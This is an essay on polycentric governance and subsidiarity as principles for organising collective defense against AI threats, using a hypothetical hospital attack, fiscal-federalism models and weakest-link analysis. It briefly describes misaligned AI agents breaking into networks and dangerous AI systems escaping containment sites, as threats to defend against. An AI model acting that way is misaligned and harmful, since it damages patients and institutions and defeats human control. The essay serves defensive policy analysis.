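# Polycentric governance and subsidiarity as design principles for collective defense against AI threats

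## What is being divided, and between whom?

In polycentric governance, several formally independent decision-making bodies take account of each other and work under some shared rules. Subsidiarity is the principle that a higher authority should act only where lower ones cannot achieve the aim well enough, and should then support them rather than absorb them. Both ideas grew out of arguments about city services, social policy and the powers of states, but they also bear on the newer problem of how a society should organize its defense against AI threats.

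The threats come from people who misuse AI and from misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their developers and users did not intend. A person can, for instance, have an AI search a company's network for weaknesses and write the code to exploit them. An AI agent, a program that can operate computers by itself, can cause damage that nobody ordered if it is misaligned. The two threats may look the same to the victim, but stopping them at the source takes different measures. Police can arrest the person behind an attack, whereas someone has to trace a misaligned agent to the machines it runs on and shut it down.

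### One hospital, seven tasks

In a hypothetical case, a town hospital runs its appointment system on an old server. A group of AI agents, working from rented computers in another country, breaks in through a flaw for which the supplier issued a fix months ago. The agents lock the patient records and move on to a laboratory that the hospital shares with three neighboring towns. The hospital's two technicians cannot tell whether criminals are directing the agents or the agents are acting on their own. Surgeons postpone operations, and ambulances drive to the next town.

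Many bodies, acting at very different times, could have made this attack less likely or less harmful. It helps to split the work of defense into separable tasks, or defensive functions.

| Function | What the work is | Who might do it in the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Deciding what developers and users of AI may build and do | A national parliament, or several states by treaty |
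| Overseeing compute | Keeping track of the chips and data centers that large AI systems need | The state where the data center stands, or the company that rents out the computers |
| Testing models | Finding out what an AI model can do, and tends to do, before and after release | The developer, a national institute or an international one |
| Hardening targets | Installing fixes, controlling access, keeping backups | The hospital, its software supplier or a regional health service |
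| Sharing warnings | Telling others about a flaw or an attack in time for them to act | An association of hospitals or a national cyber agency |
| Containing incidents | Disconnecting infected machines and stopping the attacking agents | The technicians at home; the computer provider and the police abroad |
| Recovering | Restoring data and services, and caring for patients meanwhile | The hospital, its neighbors and the regional health service |

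Testing and limits matter most for frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time.

Every row has more than one candidate, often at different levels. Nested authorities are local, national and global bodies whose territories lie inside one another and which each hold some powers of their own. The center is the highest-level authority in a given arrangement, whether national or global. The hospital's town lies inside a region and a country, but the attacking computers are in another country. Only an authority above both states would cover the whole attack, and such an authority may not exist for several of the seven functions.

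### Why defense is partly a public good

Some of this defense is an ordinary purchase, such as a backup system, which mainly serves the hospital that pays for it. Other parts are public goods, which people enjoy whether or not they have paid. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) used national defense as an example in an essay on metropolitan government, reprinted in Vincent Ostrom's *The Meaning of American Federalism* (1991). Private firms will not supply national defense, because they cannot withhold it from a citizen who refuses to pay. Citizens who expect others to pay also have reason to understate how much they want, and the country ends up with too little. A rule that keeps a dangerous model off the market likewise benefits the town even if the town paid nothing toward enforcing it.

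Many cases between the backup system and the rule involve spillover, a benefit or harm that one jurisdiction's action causes in another. For example, the old server endangered the laboratory and therefore three towns that had no say in the hospital's budget.

How individual efforts combine also varies. A weakest-link good is a shared good whose level depends on the member that contributes least. Network security is close to this when one careless clinic can let an intruder reach everyone on the network. The level of a best-shot good depends on the member that contributes most. If one laboratory finds and publishes a fix for a software flaw, nobody gains from a second, worse fix. Economies of scale, where the cost per unit falls as one producer makes more, also matter. For example, testing a model once for a thousand hospitals is cheaper than testing it a thousand times.

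Defenders need not try to prevent every attack. For fire protection, Ostrom and colleagues proposed measuring output as the losses a town would suffer with no fire service, minus the losses it does suffer. The sensible level of protection still allows some fires, because preventing the last few would cost more than the damage they do. The same holds for hospital security, but sharing its costs may be harder. Towns easily sign mutual-aid contracts for large fires, they explain, because such fires strike at random and every town can treat the risk as roughly equal. An attacker chooses its target, so a well-defended hospital may see little reason to share the costs of a badly defended one.

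### Division against concentration

If every town defends itself, the towns duplicate work and leave gaps. The gaps are the harder problem, since each town has little incentive to prevent, on its own, a harm that a wider public shares. Ostrom and colleagues had in mind air pollution, where each community excused its own failure to act by pointing to its neighbors' failure. The early United States offers a military precedent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003), the Articles of Confederation of 1781 gave the thirteen states a center too weak for law enforcement and defense, and the constitution that took effect in 1789 gave them a stronger one.

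A single strong defender avoids much of the duplication but brings other dangers. An industry or a political faction can capture it. If it requires one security program everywhere, a mistake in that program affects every hospital at once. The defender can also turn its defensive powers on the people it is supposed to protect.

Vincent Ostrom's *Polycentricity* (1972) describes a less dramatic failure, in which officials at the top of a single chain of command lose control without necessarily noticing. They have limited knowledge and too many decisions to make, and their subordinates slant reports to please them. He also argued that when one body holds the ultimate power to make, enforce and change the law, no other body can enforce the law against it.

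Bad leaders would make all this worse, but a recent model suggests that size alone can weaken a center's reasons to behave well. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, imagine groups whose members split a fixed running cost κ equally, so that each of *m* members pays κ/*m*. Compared with working alone, membership saves κ − κ/*m*, minus whatever the member loses by giving up control. The saving grows as the group grows. Each group has a self-interested center, which can exploit members for private gain and risks losing them if it does. When one member leaves, the center's own share of the cost rises by

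κ/(*m* − 1) − κ/*m* = κ/(*m*(*m* − 1)),

and this penalty shrinks as the group grows. Suppose the cost is 100. One departure from a group of two raises the center's share from 50 to 100. One departure from a group of a hundred raises it from 1 to about 1.01. Beyond a certain size, the prospect of losing a member no longer outweighs the gain from exploiting one.

The model assumes that nobody replaces a departed member and that exit is the only punishment. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that audits, legal sanctions or a collective walkout could keep larger groups accountable. They tested the model on simulated societies of 30 AI agents, which is weak evidence about governments. For defense, though, the model may be too optimistic in assuming that members can leave. A hospital cannot leave the territory of its national cyber agency, and in the model exit does not discipline a center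 whose members never leave, so the agency needs some other check.

People who agree that a central authority may take too much power still disagree about how to prevent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that, in the debate over the American constitution, the Anti-federalists feared the center would gradually usurp the powers of the states. James Madison and Alexander Hamilton wanted defense in central hands. They argued that the safeguard lay in how the central authority was composed, rather than in narrowing its powers over defense.

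### Three traditions

Subsidiarity is the oldest of the three replies to the dilemma considered here, and it entered modern politics largely through Catholic social teaching. The Vatican's *Quadragesimo anno* (1931), a letter by Pope Pius XI on the social order, calls it an injustice to assign to a higher association what lesser ones can do. It also gives higher bodies a duty to help the lower ones. The letter concedes that changed conditions have moved many tasks to large associations, and it leaves to the state what only the state can do: "directing, watching, urging, restraining." Part of its argument is practical, since a state that takes on lesser matters scatters its efforts. The Maastricht Treaty (European Union, 1992) contains a legal version of the principle, under which the Union may act in shared fields only where member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim and the Union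 can do better. E-International Relations describes the core of the principle as shifting the burden of proof to the central body. A national agency that wanted to run the hospital's computers would have to show why the hospital could not run them with help.

Polycentric governance became established in political science through a debate about American cities. Reformers thought metropolitan areas with many overlapping cities, counties and special districts were chaotic, and proposed merging them into one government. Ostrom and colleagues, who called this single government "Gargantua", thought it would suit some services, such as airports and imported water, but would be slow and clumsy with local ones. They argued that many independent centers of decision-making could work as a coherent system if they competed, made contracts with each other and had somewhere to take their disputes. They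 also distinguished provision, which is deciding on, paying for and overseeing a service, from production, which is carrying it out and can be done by a different body. Lakewood, a city near Los Angeles incorporated in 1954, became the model for cities that bought services from the county. The county sold policing in units of one patrol car on continuous duty, so a city could decide how much policing it wanted while the county produced it on a larger scale. A hospital could likewise decide how much network monitoring it wants and buy it from an organization that produces it on a larger scale.

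Vincent and Elinor Ostrom continued this work at Indiana University in Bloomington, where they founded a research workshop in 1973. The Bloomington school, as it became known, added field studies of communities that manage shared resources by their own rules. Elinor Ostrom received the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics for that research.

Fiscal federalism is the branch of economics that studies which level of government should supply and pay for which public service. Wallace Oates's *Fiscal Federalism* (1972) gave it a standard formulation. Central supply tends to be uniform even where needs differ, while local supply neglects spillovers into other jurisdictions. His theorem, as summarized in *Optimal fiscal federalism*, is that local supply is preferable when there are no spillovers. His later survey, *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism* (1999), also covers competition between jurisdictions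 and "laboratory federalism", the idea that local governments learn from each other's experiments. A rural clinic and a university hospital need different security, which favors local choice, but a breach at either can spread to its neighbors, which counts against it.

### What polycentric does not mean

In a merely decentralized system, a center grants authority and can take it back. For example, a health ministry might let hospitals choose their own security software but be able to withdraw that permission by letter. In a polycentric system, the hospitals or their regions would hold the authority to choose in their own right.

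Without coordination, a system of independent units is merely fragmented. Ostrom gave three conditions for a polycentric system to perform efficiently: the units match the reach of the services they supply, they cooperate where joint work benefits them, and they have some arrangement for resolving conflicts. He also admitted that the 1961 essay had neglected shared rules. He took that element from Michael Polanyi, to whom he traced the term "polycentricity" and who had described markets and courts as orders in which independent parties adjust to each other under general rules. Overlap alone is little evidence of either waste or added protection. The FBI and a local police force both fight crime, yet they may offer different services to different publics. Having two agencies watch the hospital's network may be wasteful, or one may catch what the other misses.

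In a federal order, at least two levels of government each have final authority over some matters, typically under a constitution that neither level can change alone. A confederation has a weaker center, and its members can usually leave. In the Ostroms' usage, a polycentric system can include either form, along with courts, companies and associations that fall outside any territorial hierarchy, and it can have binding common rules. Some recent writing on AI uses "polycentric" differently. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to governance that emerges from independent participants with no central authority, and reserves "federated" for organizations under a common framework that binds them all.

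Most work that applies these ideas to AI concerns governance in general. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that spreading decision rights over many centers can succeed where a single planner fails, because central schemes suppress practical local knowledge. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether a superintelligent AI could legitimately hold a limited governing role. He finds that subsidiarity can support such a role for problems that human institutions cannot handle, but that the AI's superior ability would create constant pressure to widen its mandate. Neither work offers a plan for defending institutions such as hospitals. The case for polycentric defense has to be assembled from research on city services, shared resources, public finance, constitutional law and cyber security, and much of that research concerns problems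 such as smog or water supply, which, unlike attackers, do not adapt to countermeasures.

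## When does central provision beat local provision?

The usual starting point is Oates's theorem. It assumes that each region's supply of a public service benefits only that region's residents, and that a unit costs the same whether the region or the center supplies it. It also assumes that the center must give every region the same amount, while each region picks the amount that serves its residents best. Under those conditions, local supply produces at least as much total welfare as central supply, and more whenever the regions want different amounts.

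The proof is that a region choosing for itself can always provide the amount the center would have picked, and will provide a different amount only if its residents gain.

Defense against AI threats fails several of the theorem's conditions because it involves spillovers and economies of scale. These favor central provision, while differences in needs between places favor local provision. The theorem alone cannot show which factors outweigh the others in a given case.

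### Two regions, worked through

Suppose region 1 has a few rural clinics and region 2 has a university hospital. Region 1 values each unit of protection at a₁ = 4, and region 2 at a₂ = 8. Region i supplies gᵢ units at a cost of gᵢ²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. A share s of what one region supplies also protects its neighbor. Region i's welfare is then

aᵢ(gᵢ + s·gⱼ) − gᵢ²/2.

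At s = 0 nothing spills over. At s = 1 a region benefits as much from its neighbor's protection as from its own.

If the regions choose separately, each adds protection until the cost of the next unit (gᵢ) equals what that unit is worth at home (aᵢ). Region 1 therefore supplies 4 units and region 2 supplies 8. These amounts do not change with s, because neither region counts the benefit to the other. Region 1's welfare is 4(4 + 8s) − 8 = 8 + 32s, and region 2's is 8(8 + 4s) − 32 = 32 + 32s. The total is 40 + 64s.

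Now suppose a center chooses one level g for both regions to maximize total welfare. Total welfare is 12(1 + s)g − g², so the center chooses g = 6(1 + s), which gives a total of 36(1 + s)². With no spillover, the center supplies 6 units everywhere, two too many for region 1 and two too few for region 2. Each region loses 2, and the total falls from 40 to 36. As s rises, the center supplies more, while the separate regions do not. Central and local provision give the same total when 9s² + 2s − 1 = 0, or s ≈ 0.24, and central provision gives a higher total when s is above that.

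This threshold comes from comparing each arrangement with the best possible one, in which each region supplies aᵢ + s·aⱼ, counting its neighbor's benefit along with its own. Separate choice falls short of that ideal by 40s² because each region ignores its neighbor's benefit, while uniform central provision falls short by 4(1 − s)² because it treats different regions alike. In general, the loss from uniform provision is (a₂ − a₁)²(1 − s)²/4, so it grows with the square of the gap between the regions' needs. If the needs were 2 and 10, central provision would be better only above s ≈ 0.36. If both were 6, it would be better with any spillover.

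Central provision can raise the total while leaving one region worse off. At s = 0.25, the total is 56.25 under central provision and 56 under local provision, but region 1 drops from 16 to about 9.4 while region 2 climbs from 40 to about 46.9. Region 1 has modest needs and pays for a level of protection that mostly suits region 2. Unless region 2 compensates it, region 1 has good reason to resist central provision.

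To include economies of scale, suppose each facility has a fixed cost of 4, which the center pays once and separate regions pay twice. With no spillover, local supply then yields 40 − 8 = 32 and central supply yields 36 − 4 = 32. The saving exactly offsets the loss from uniformity, so any spillover makes central supply better. With a fixed cost of 2, the spillover threshold falls from 0.24 to about 0.15.

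### Paying regions for what spills over

A matching grant can lead a region to account for its neighbors without a central policy that ignores regional differences. The center adds a fixed proportion to what the region spends on a particular item, and the region decides how much to buy. The grant makes protection cheaper for the region, which then buys more of it. The matching rate should be higher where more of the benefit spills over to other regions. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, a survey of the field (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024), traces this remedy to Oates.

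At s = 0.25, each unit that region 1 supplies is worth 4 at home and 8 × 0.25 = 2 in region 2, for a total of 6. Region 1 will supply 6 units if the center pays a third of its costs, because the sixth unit costs 6 and the region's share is then 4, equal to the unit's value at home. Each unit from region 2 is worth 8 + 1 = 9, and the center needs to pay only a ninth of the cost for region 2 to supply 9 units. The center therefore adds 50 cents to every dollar region 1 spends of its own money and 12.5 cents to every dollar region 2 spends. After subtracting the taxes that fund these grants, total welfare is (6² + 9²)/2 = 58.5.

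| Spillover s | Separate choice | One central level | Separate choice with grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 36 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 56 | 56.25 | 58.5 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 81 | 82 |
| 1 | 104 | 144 | 144 |

This is the formal argument for nested authorities, in which the regions keep the decisions that depend on local needs and the center corrects only the part they would otherwise neglect. The advantage of nesting over a uniform center shrinks as s rises and disappears at s = 1, because both regions should then supply 12 units.

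Grants don't capture economies of scale, though. With the fixed cost of 4 per facility and s = 0.25, two regions with grants yield 50.5 and the uniform center yields 52.25. The regions would again yield more than the center, at 54.5, if they bought their different amounts from one shared facility, as cities around Los Angeles bought patrol cars from the county.

Grants also cannot work when a region has no need of its own for the service. In the example, the center has to pay a share s·aⱼ/(aᵢ + s·aⱼ) of region i's costs, and this share approaches 100% as the region's own need approaches zero. A country that rents out the computers behind an attack, and suffers nothing from it, is close to that position. Agrawal and colleagues make the general point that when the effects on other regions are large enough, the correct matching rate becomes infinite and the service has to be centralized.

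Regions might be able to do without a center by paying each other for protection. If region 1 raises its protection from 4 to 6 units, it loses 2 and region 2 gains 4, so a payment of 3 from region 2 leaves both better off. Some theoretical work finds that voluntary transfers between communities can remove the need for central intervention, even with spillovers. Agrawal and colleagues regard those results as exceptions to the general view that spillovers lead to inefficiency. A contract also looks harder to arrange among two hundred regions than between two, because each has reason to wait for the others to pay.

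There is little evidence on how well grants perform. When the Canadian government capped its matching grants to some provinces, those provinces cut the affected spending relative to provinces without a cap, which suggests that matching grants work as intended. But regions may relabel other spending to qualify, as a hospital service could by recording its ordinary computer purchases as security. Agrawal and colleagues know of no empirical study that measures whether matching grants raise welfare overall. The 58.5 in the example also depends on the center knowing s, a₁ and a₂, and nobody has comparable figures for protection against AI attacks.

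### Why would a center treat everyone alike?

A center with that much knowledge could reach 58.5 without grants by ordering 6 units for region 1 and 9 for region 2. Oates avoided this difficulty partly by definition, since he associated central decision-making with uniform supply and treated a center that tailored supply to each region as equivalent to a federal system. The definition does not explain why a real center would fail to tailor supply.

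One explanation is that, as Oates argued, local governments know local preferences and costs that a central agency is unlikely to know. Koethenbuerger (2007), in *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”*, points out that regions may not answer truthfully if the center asks. A region with low needs has reason to misreport them because it would become a large net contributor if the center acted on an honest report. Unable to trust the reports, the center may end up treating every region the same. A hospital has a similar reason to describe its defenses as adequate if it expects a security audit to lead to a bill.

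The other explanation is political. In *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, Besley and Coate (2003) drop the assumption that a central government must provide the same amount to every district. They model it as a legislature of locally elected representatives who spend money contributed by all districts. Because the costs are shared, the districts' interests conflict. In one version, a representative chosen at random decides for everyone, to represent whichever coalition happens to hold power. That representative favors the home district and provides for the other only to the extent that the home district also benefits. In another version, the representatives cooperate to maximize their joint benefit, but voters can undo much of the gain by electing representatives whose tastes differ from their own. For example, a district may benefit from electing someone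 who wants more spending than its voters do, because other districts share the cost.

In the random-representative version of the two-region example, one region's representative chooses both levels and each region pays half the total cost. With no spillover, a representative from region 1 orders 8 units for region 1 and none for region 2. Region 1 gains 16, while region 2 pays 16 and gets no benefit, so total welfare is zero, compared with 40 under separate choice. With spillovers, total welfare is 128s whichever region the representative comes from. This exceeds the 40 + 64s under separate choice only when s is above 0.625. The threshold was 0.24 with a well-meaning center that set a uniform level, so moving control to self-interested politicians more than doubles the spillover needed to justify centralization.

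Koethenbuerger notes that a rule forcing the center to treat all regions alike can raise welfare by reducing the incentive to spend shared money on favored districts. If the example's self-interested representative has to choose one level for both regions, total welfare becomes 32(1 + s)², and the threshold falls back to 0.5. At s = 0.25, welfare is 50 with the rule and 32 without it. When the center is well-meaning and well-informed, the same rule lowers welfare by 2.25. People who distrust the center may reasonably accept that loss, even though a uniform security program fits many hospitals poorly.

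Besley and Coate's analysis largely preserves Oates's conclusion. As Agrawal and colleagues summarize it, local supply is still better when spillovers are below some critical level, and central supply is better above it. The rule changes only slightly when legislators cooperate. But in Besley and Coate's account, the reason for preferring local supply is how politicians behave, rather than a central government's inability to tailor supply to each area.

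### When more spillover helps the regions

In the two-region example every increase in s improves the center's position. Koethenbuerger shows that this need not happen. He keeps the benevolent, uniform center but varies how quickly the benefit of extra protection tails off. A small rise in spillover lets each region enjoy more of what its neighbor already supplies, so it helps most under whichever arrangement spends more. If W is the center's lead in total welfare, then

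dW/ds = (central spending − separate spending)/(1 + s).

Separate regions usually spend too little, because each relies on the other. Yet if spillovers are small and the benefits of protection diminish slowly, a region with high needs may spend so much on itself that the two regions together outspend the center. Koethenbuerger illustrates his model with need levels of 2 and 7. If the benefit of each extra unit is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount supplied, his formulas give total spending of 53 by the separate regions and 40.5 by the center at zero spillover, and welfare is 12.5 higher under local supply. At a spillover of 0.08, this advantage grows to about 13.2.

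He also proves that this can happen only where local supply is already the better choice. Once central supply is better, more spillover always increases its advantage, so the better choice switches at most once. His model therefore still supports the practical rule that high spillovers favor the center and low ones favor the regions. But evidence of growing spillovers between hospitals does not by itself prove that the case for centralizing has become stronger. Koethenbuerger adds that the better choice might switch more than once if the center had advantages besides taking spillovers into account. Economies of scale are such an advantage, and they are common in cyber defense.

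### A tier in the middle, and the best size

Most countries have more than two levels of government to choose from. *On the optimal allocation of responsibilities among national and subnational governments* (Shani and Reingewertz, 2024) extends the theory to three tiers: local, regional and national. The later version of the paper cites an OECD survey of 135 countries, 72% of which had at least two levels of government below the national one.

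In their model each resident wants a certain number of units of a service, gets no value from units beyond that number, and pays for all of them through taxes. If a government supplies the average amount Q, the benefit per resident is

Q(V − C) − ½·V·D,

where V is the value of a unit, C is its cost, and D is how far residents' wants lie from the average, on average. Moving a service up a tier usually lowers C, because one producer serves more people, but it raises D, because those people differ more. The move pays only if the saving exceeds the loss from the poorer fit. Suppose residents want 10 units on average, each worth 3, and a regional producer saves 0.2 per unit, or 2 per resident. If D rises by 1, the loss is 1.5 and the region should take over. If D rises by 2, the loss is 3 and the service should stay with the towns. Officials can then apply the same test to the step from region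 to nation, and it may come out differently.

A region can also account for spillovers among its own towns, which removes one of the usual reasons for national provision. In the example of the hospital that shared a laboratory with three neighboring towns, a regional health service could weigh the danger to all four towns without involving the national government. The 2024 version of Shani and Reingewertz's paper presented regional provision as optimal for local public goods with spillovers, but the later version claims only that it may be.

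They argue that local supply is better, regardless of spillovers, if the towns' wants differ enough. That conclusion would be risky to apply to network security, because the spillovers in their model come from residents who choose to use a better service in the next town, such as a school with advanced science classes. A hospital infected with malware from its neighbor's server has made no such choice, and the harm does not shrink when the two towns want different things.

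Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore applied a similar trade-off to whole countries in *The Size of Nations* (2003), balancing the benefits of size against the costs of a more varied population. A simple version places people evenly along a line according to the policy they want. A country covering a length n of the line adopts the policy at its midpoint, so its average resident lives n/4 away from it. If the government has a fixed cost k and each unit of distance costs a resident b, the average cost per resident is proportional to

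k/n + b·n/4,

which is lowest at n = 2√(k/b). A fourfold increase in the fixed cost only doubles the best size. Since k and b differ from one service to another, the best size does too, and no single set of borders will suit every defensive function. Setting up a separate district for each function would solve that problem but create others. Agrawal and colleagues observe that it can make sense to supply police and fire protection to the same population, even if their ideal sizes differ, because producing them together saves money.

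France offers a large-scale test of pooling below the national level. Every town must join an inter-municipal body that runs services such as water and waste collection, while the towns keep other tasks. Breuillé and colleagues (2018), as reported in the survey, used data on 36,000 municipalities and found that the towns' own tax rates fell but the combined tax bill rose by 35% on average. Some of the extra money may have bought better services, but savings of scale did not lead to lower taxes. Tricaud (2021) found that rural towns forced by law to join lost services such as libraries to larger towns nearby, while towns that had joined voluntarily saw no similar effects. Likewise, if a region merges its hospitals' security teams, a small hospital could lose its experts to the biggest city.

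### Evidence from actual federations

The advantage of local provision depends on needs differing from place to place. Charles Tiebout, who later co-wrote the 1961 essay on metropolitan government with Ostrom and Warren, proposed in 1956 that people create these differences by moving to communities whose mix of services and taxes suits them. Residents of each community then have more similar needs, so local choices fit them better. The model assumes that moving is free, that people know what every community offers, and that one community's services do not affect other communities.

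Agrawal and colleagues review tests of Tiebout's idea, which have produced mixed results. Banzhaf and Walsh (2008) found that people move into areas where industrial pollution has fallen, and Eberts and Gronberg (1981) found that incomes within school districts vary less in metropolitan areas with more districts. Rhode and Strumpf (2003), however, found that communities have grown more similar over time, the opposite of what they expected from the model. In any case, few households are likely to choose a town for the security of its hospital's servers. The local differences that matter for defense probably come more from hospitals' equipment and patients than from households sorting themselves among towns.

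Studies of reforms support local choice more directly. After Bolivia gave localities larger grants and more control over them, investment followed local needs more closely. When Norway loosened its rules on how municipalities divided their grants between services, spending began to respond to local demand. Both reforms left much of the financing with the central government, so they are better evidence for combining central money with local decisions than for full local independence.

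The COVID-19 pandemic resembles an AI attack more closely than schools or libraries do, because infection crosses borders. Elenev and colleagues (2021), using data on American counties, concluded that restrictions in one county mainly helped its neighbors, which implies that counties deciding alone would restrict too little. Renne and colleagues (2020) calculated that the federal government could have prevented over two-thirds of American deaths in the first wave by copying the earliest and strictest states. That figure leaves out the economic cost of restrictions. Both this cost and the spread of the disease varied by region, and after accounting for both, Agrawal and colleagues find the strongest case for central decisions that differ by region. This counts against Oates's assumption that central provision is uniform, and it favors a central authority that can tailor policy to each region,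 provided it has the information and the motive to do so.

If the national government pays for disaster recovery, local governments have less reason to pay for prevention, and Wildasin (2011) concludes that the national government then has to require preventive measures. Similarly, a national fund that restored every hacked hospital would give hospitals less reason to pay for backups and software updates. It is therefore hard to assign responsibility for recovery and hardening separately.

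Local governments can fail their residents, a possibility the worked example leaves out. In Pakistan, Jacoby and colleagues (2021) found more theft and a distribution more favorable to large landowners in irrigation systems run by local farmer organizations than in centrally run ones. In Malawi, however, local chiefs directed subsidies more efficiently than a central mechanism did, apparently because they knew more about their villages. Local knowledge seems to be an advantage, but it does not stop local elites from favoring themselves. Agrawal and colleagues judge that research since the early 2000s has dampened optimism about decentralization in developing countries.

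### An adversary, and a center to fear

All of these models treat the threat as fixed. But if region 2 hardens its hospital, an attacker may turn to the clinics in region 1, so that protecting one region harms the other. In the worked example, this makes the spillover s negative. At s = −0.1 the regions should supply 3.2 and 7.6 units, but separately they still supply 4 and 8, which is now too much, whereas with a positive spillover it was too little. Separate provision loses only 0.4 at that level, while a uniform center would lose 4.84. Interdependence between regions therefore does not always favor a uniform center, and officials need to know the sign of a spillover as well as its size.

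The formula also simply adds a share of the neighbor's protection to one's own. It therefore fits neither weakest-link nor best-shot goods.

The example also leaves out failures that strike everywhere at once. Suppose any security program has a one in ten chance of containing a flaw that an attacker finds. Both hospitals then go down together one time in ten if the regions share a program, but only one time in a hundred if they use two programs whose flaws are independent. The average number of hospitals lost, which is all the example measures, is the same either way. The difference is large for patients, because ambulances can take them to the next town only if its hospital is working.

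The models largely omit the risk that a center will turn its powers on the people it protects. In Besley and Coate's model, politicians spend shared money unfairly, which is a milder danger. One could subtract an expected loss from abuse. At s = 0.25, a loss of just over 0.25 would cancel the uniform center's lead, but at s = 0.5 the lead is 9, and only a much larger loss would reverse the result. However, this treats abuse as an ordinary loss that voters can notice and stop. A center that controls the computers of every hospital, court and newspaper might be able to prevent voters from doing either. Grants reduce this danger but do not remove it, because an authority that pays a third of a region's security budget can threaten to stop paying.

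## How do one weak member or one strong member change the answer?

In the two-region example, protection adds up, so a unit helps no matter which region supplies it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that economists had traditionally assumed this about public goods. He described other rules that matter in practice, including the weakest-link rule, where the smallest contribution determines how much of the good everyone gets, and the best-shot rule, where the largest does.

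These rules change the comparison between central and local provision. In the table, the regions still have needs of 4 and 8, and supplying g units still costs a region g²/2. The first row repeats the case of full spillover, in which the two regions' supplies are added together.

| How contributions combine | Separate choice | One central level | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 104 | 144 | 144 |
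| Weakest link | 32 | 36 | 36 |
| Best shot | 64 | 36 | 72 |

With a weakest-link good, region 1 stops at 4 units, and region 2 gains nothing by going further alone. A center would order 6 units from both. Uniformity, the center's main defect in the earlier example, does no harm here because nobody benefits from protection above the lower of the two levels. The regions could also reach 6 without a center. Region 1 would lose a net 2 and region 2 would gain a net 6, so a payment of 3 from region 2 to region 1 would leave both better off.

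The uniform order does much worse than separate choice for a best-shot good, because it makes both regions supply the same thing. If they choose separately, region 2 supplies 8 units and region 1 supplies none. The best arrangement is for one region to supply 12 units. Region 2 would agree to do this if region 1 paid it at least 8, and region 1 would gain from any payment below 16.

Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* applies the same distinction to countries, using the names "aggregate efforts", "weakest links" and "single best efforts". His examples in a 2007 Carnegie Council talk, also titled *Why Cooperate?*, included mitigating climate change, eradicating polio and deflecting an asteroid. A review of the book points out that the world can limit climate change without Monaco or Montenegro, whose emissions are tiny, but cannot eradicate polio without them.

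### Fifty sites and fifty teams

Suppose fifty sites each house a dangerous AI system, and each has a 99% chance of keeping it contained for a year. If the sites fail independently, the chance that all fifty succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Raising each site's chance to 99.9% raises the combined chance to about 95%. But if one site has only a 60% chance, the combined chance cannot exceed 60%, however good the other forty-nine are.

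The weak site is therefore the obvious place to spend money. If forty-nine sites each have a 99% chance of holding and one has a 60% chance, the probability that all fifty hold is 0.37. Cutting the failure rate of the forty-nine good sites by nine-tenths raises this to 0.57, while bringing the weak site up to 99% raises it to 0.61. This rule is softer than Hirshleifer's because every site still affects the result, but the weakest one matters far more than its share.

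Only one team needs to find a fix for a newly discovered flaw. If fifty teams each have an independent 5% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.92. Ten teams would reach only 0.40, but a second fifty would add just 0.07. If all fifty try the same approach, however, they succeed or fail together, and the chance stays near 5%. Funders therefore need to support different approaches, including some that look second-best.

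Copying has the opposite effect on containment. If all fifty sites used one method and could only fail together, the chance of a year without any escape would be 0.99, compared with 0.61 if their methods were independent. The average number of failures stays the same, as it did for the two hospitals that shared a security program, so copying helps only if the first escape causes nearly all the damage.

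### Smallpox

Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good because a virus that survived in one country could return to all the others. The campaign succeeded in 1980, after a decade of intensified effort. Some countries could not have eliminated the disease alone, so eradication depended on whether others would help them.

The smallpox campaign had trouble raising money and nearly failed, even though its worldwide benefits exceeded its costs by more than 400 to 1. According to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, Barrett blamed this partly on free riding among the developed countries that were asked to pay. The weakest-link good depended on a second good, money for the weak members. Any rich country could supply that money, and each could hope the others would.

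The New Republic's *Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations* concludes that global institutions are probably necessary for eradication, citing Barrett's 2003 finding that every eradication effort except the one against smallpox had failed. A global program begun in 1994 later eradicated rinderpest, a cattle disease. But global institutions don't have to be in command. In the smallpox campaign, the World Health Organization coordinated and advised, while national health services did most of the vaccinating.

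The comparison between smallpox and AI has limits. The work on a disease ends once it is eradicated, but the fifty sites have to succeed every year. No company made money from smallpox, so the campaign could treat a country that still had the disease as one that needed help, whereas a company or country that runs a dangerous AI system may want to keep it.

### When other members' neglect makes protection pointless

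Members who can afford protection may still decide against it, because their own protection doesn't stop threats that other members let through. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) illustrates this with airlines that screen their own passengers' bags but load bags transferred from other airlines unchecked. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 entered the baggage system in Malta and reached the plane in London by way of Frankfurt.

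In their model, an unprotected member suffers a loss L from its own negligence with probability p. Protection removes that risk at a cost c, but it does not reduce the probability q that an unprotected neighbor passes on a disaster of its own. They assume that several disasters are no worse than one.

Suppose there are two members, with p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 100 and a protection cost of 18.5. If its neighbor has invested, a member pays 18.5 for protection or expects to lose 20 without it, so it invests. If its neighbor has not invested, the member expects to lose 28.5 with protection, including its cost, and 28 without, so it does not invest. The outcome where both invest and the outcome where neither does are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither member gains by changing its choice alone.

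The problem gets worse in a computer network, where one infected machine can reach all the others. When none of the other n − 1 members has invested, all of them fail to infect a given member with probability (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. Only in that case does the member's own protection save it from a loss. It therefore invests only if

c < p(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹L.

With the same p, q and L, the threshold is 18 for two members, 13.1 for five, 7.7 for ten and 2.7 for twenty. Suppose protection costs 15 in a network of twenty. Each member pays 15 and loses nothing more if everyone invests, but expects to lose about 89 if nobody does. Even so, no member will invest alone, because 15 is above the threshold of 2.7. Each would invest if it knew the others would, so its refusal isn't selfish in the usual sense.

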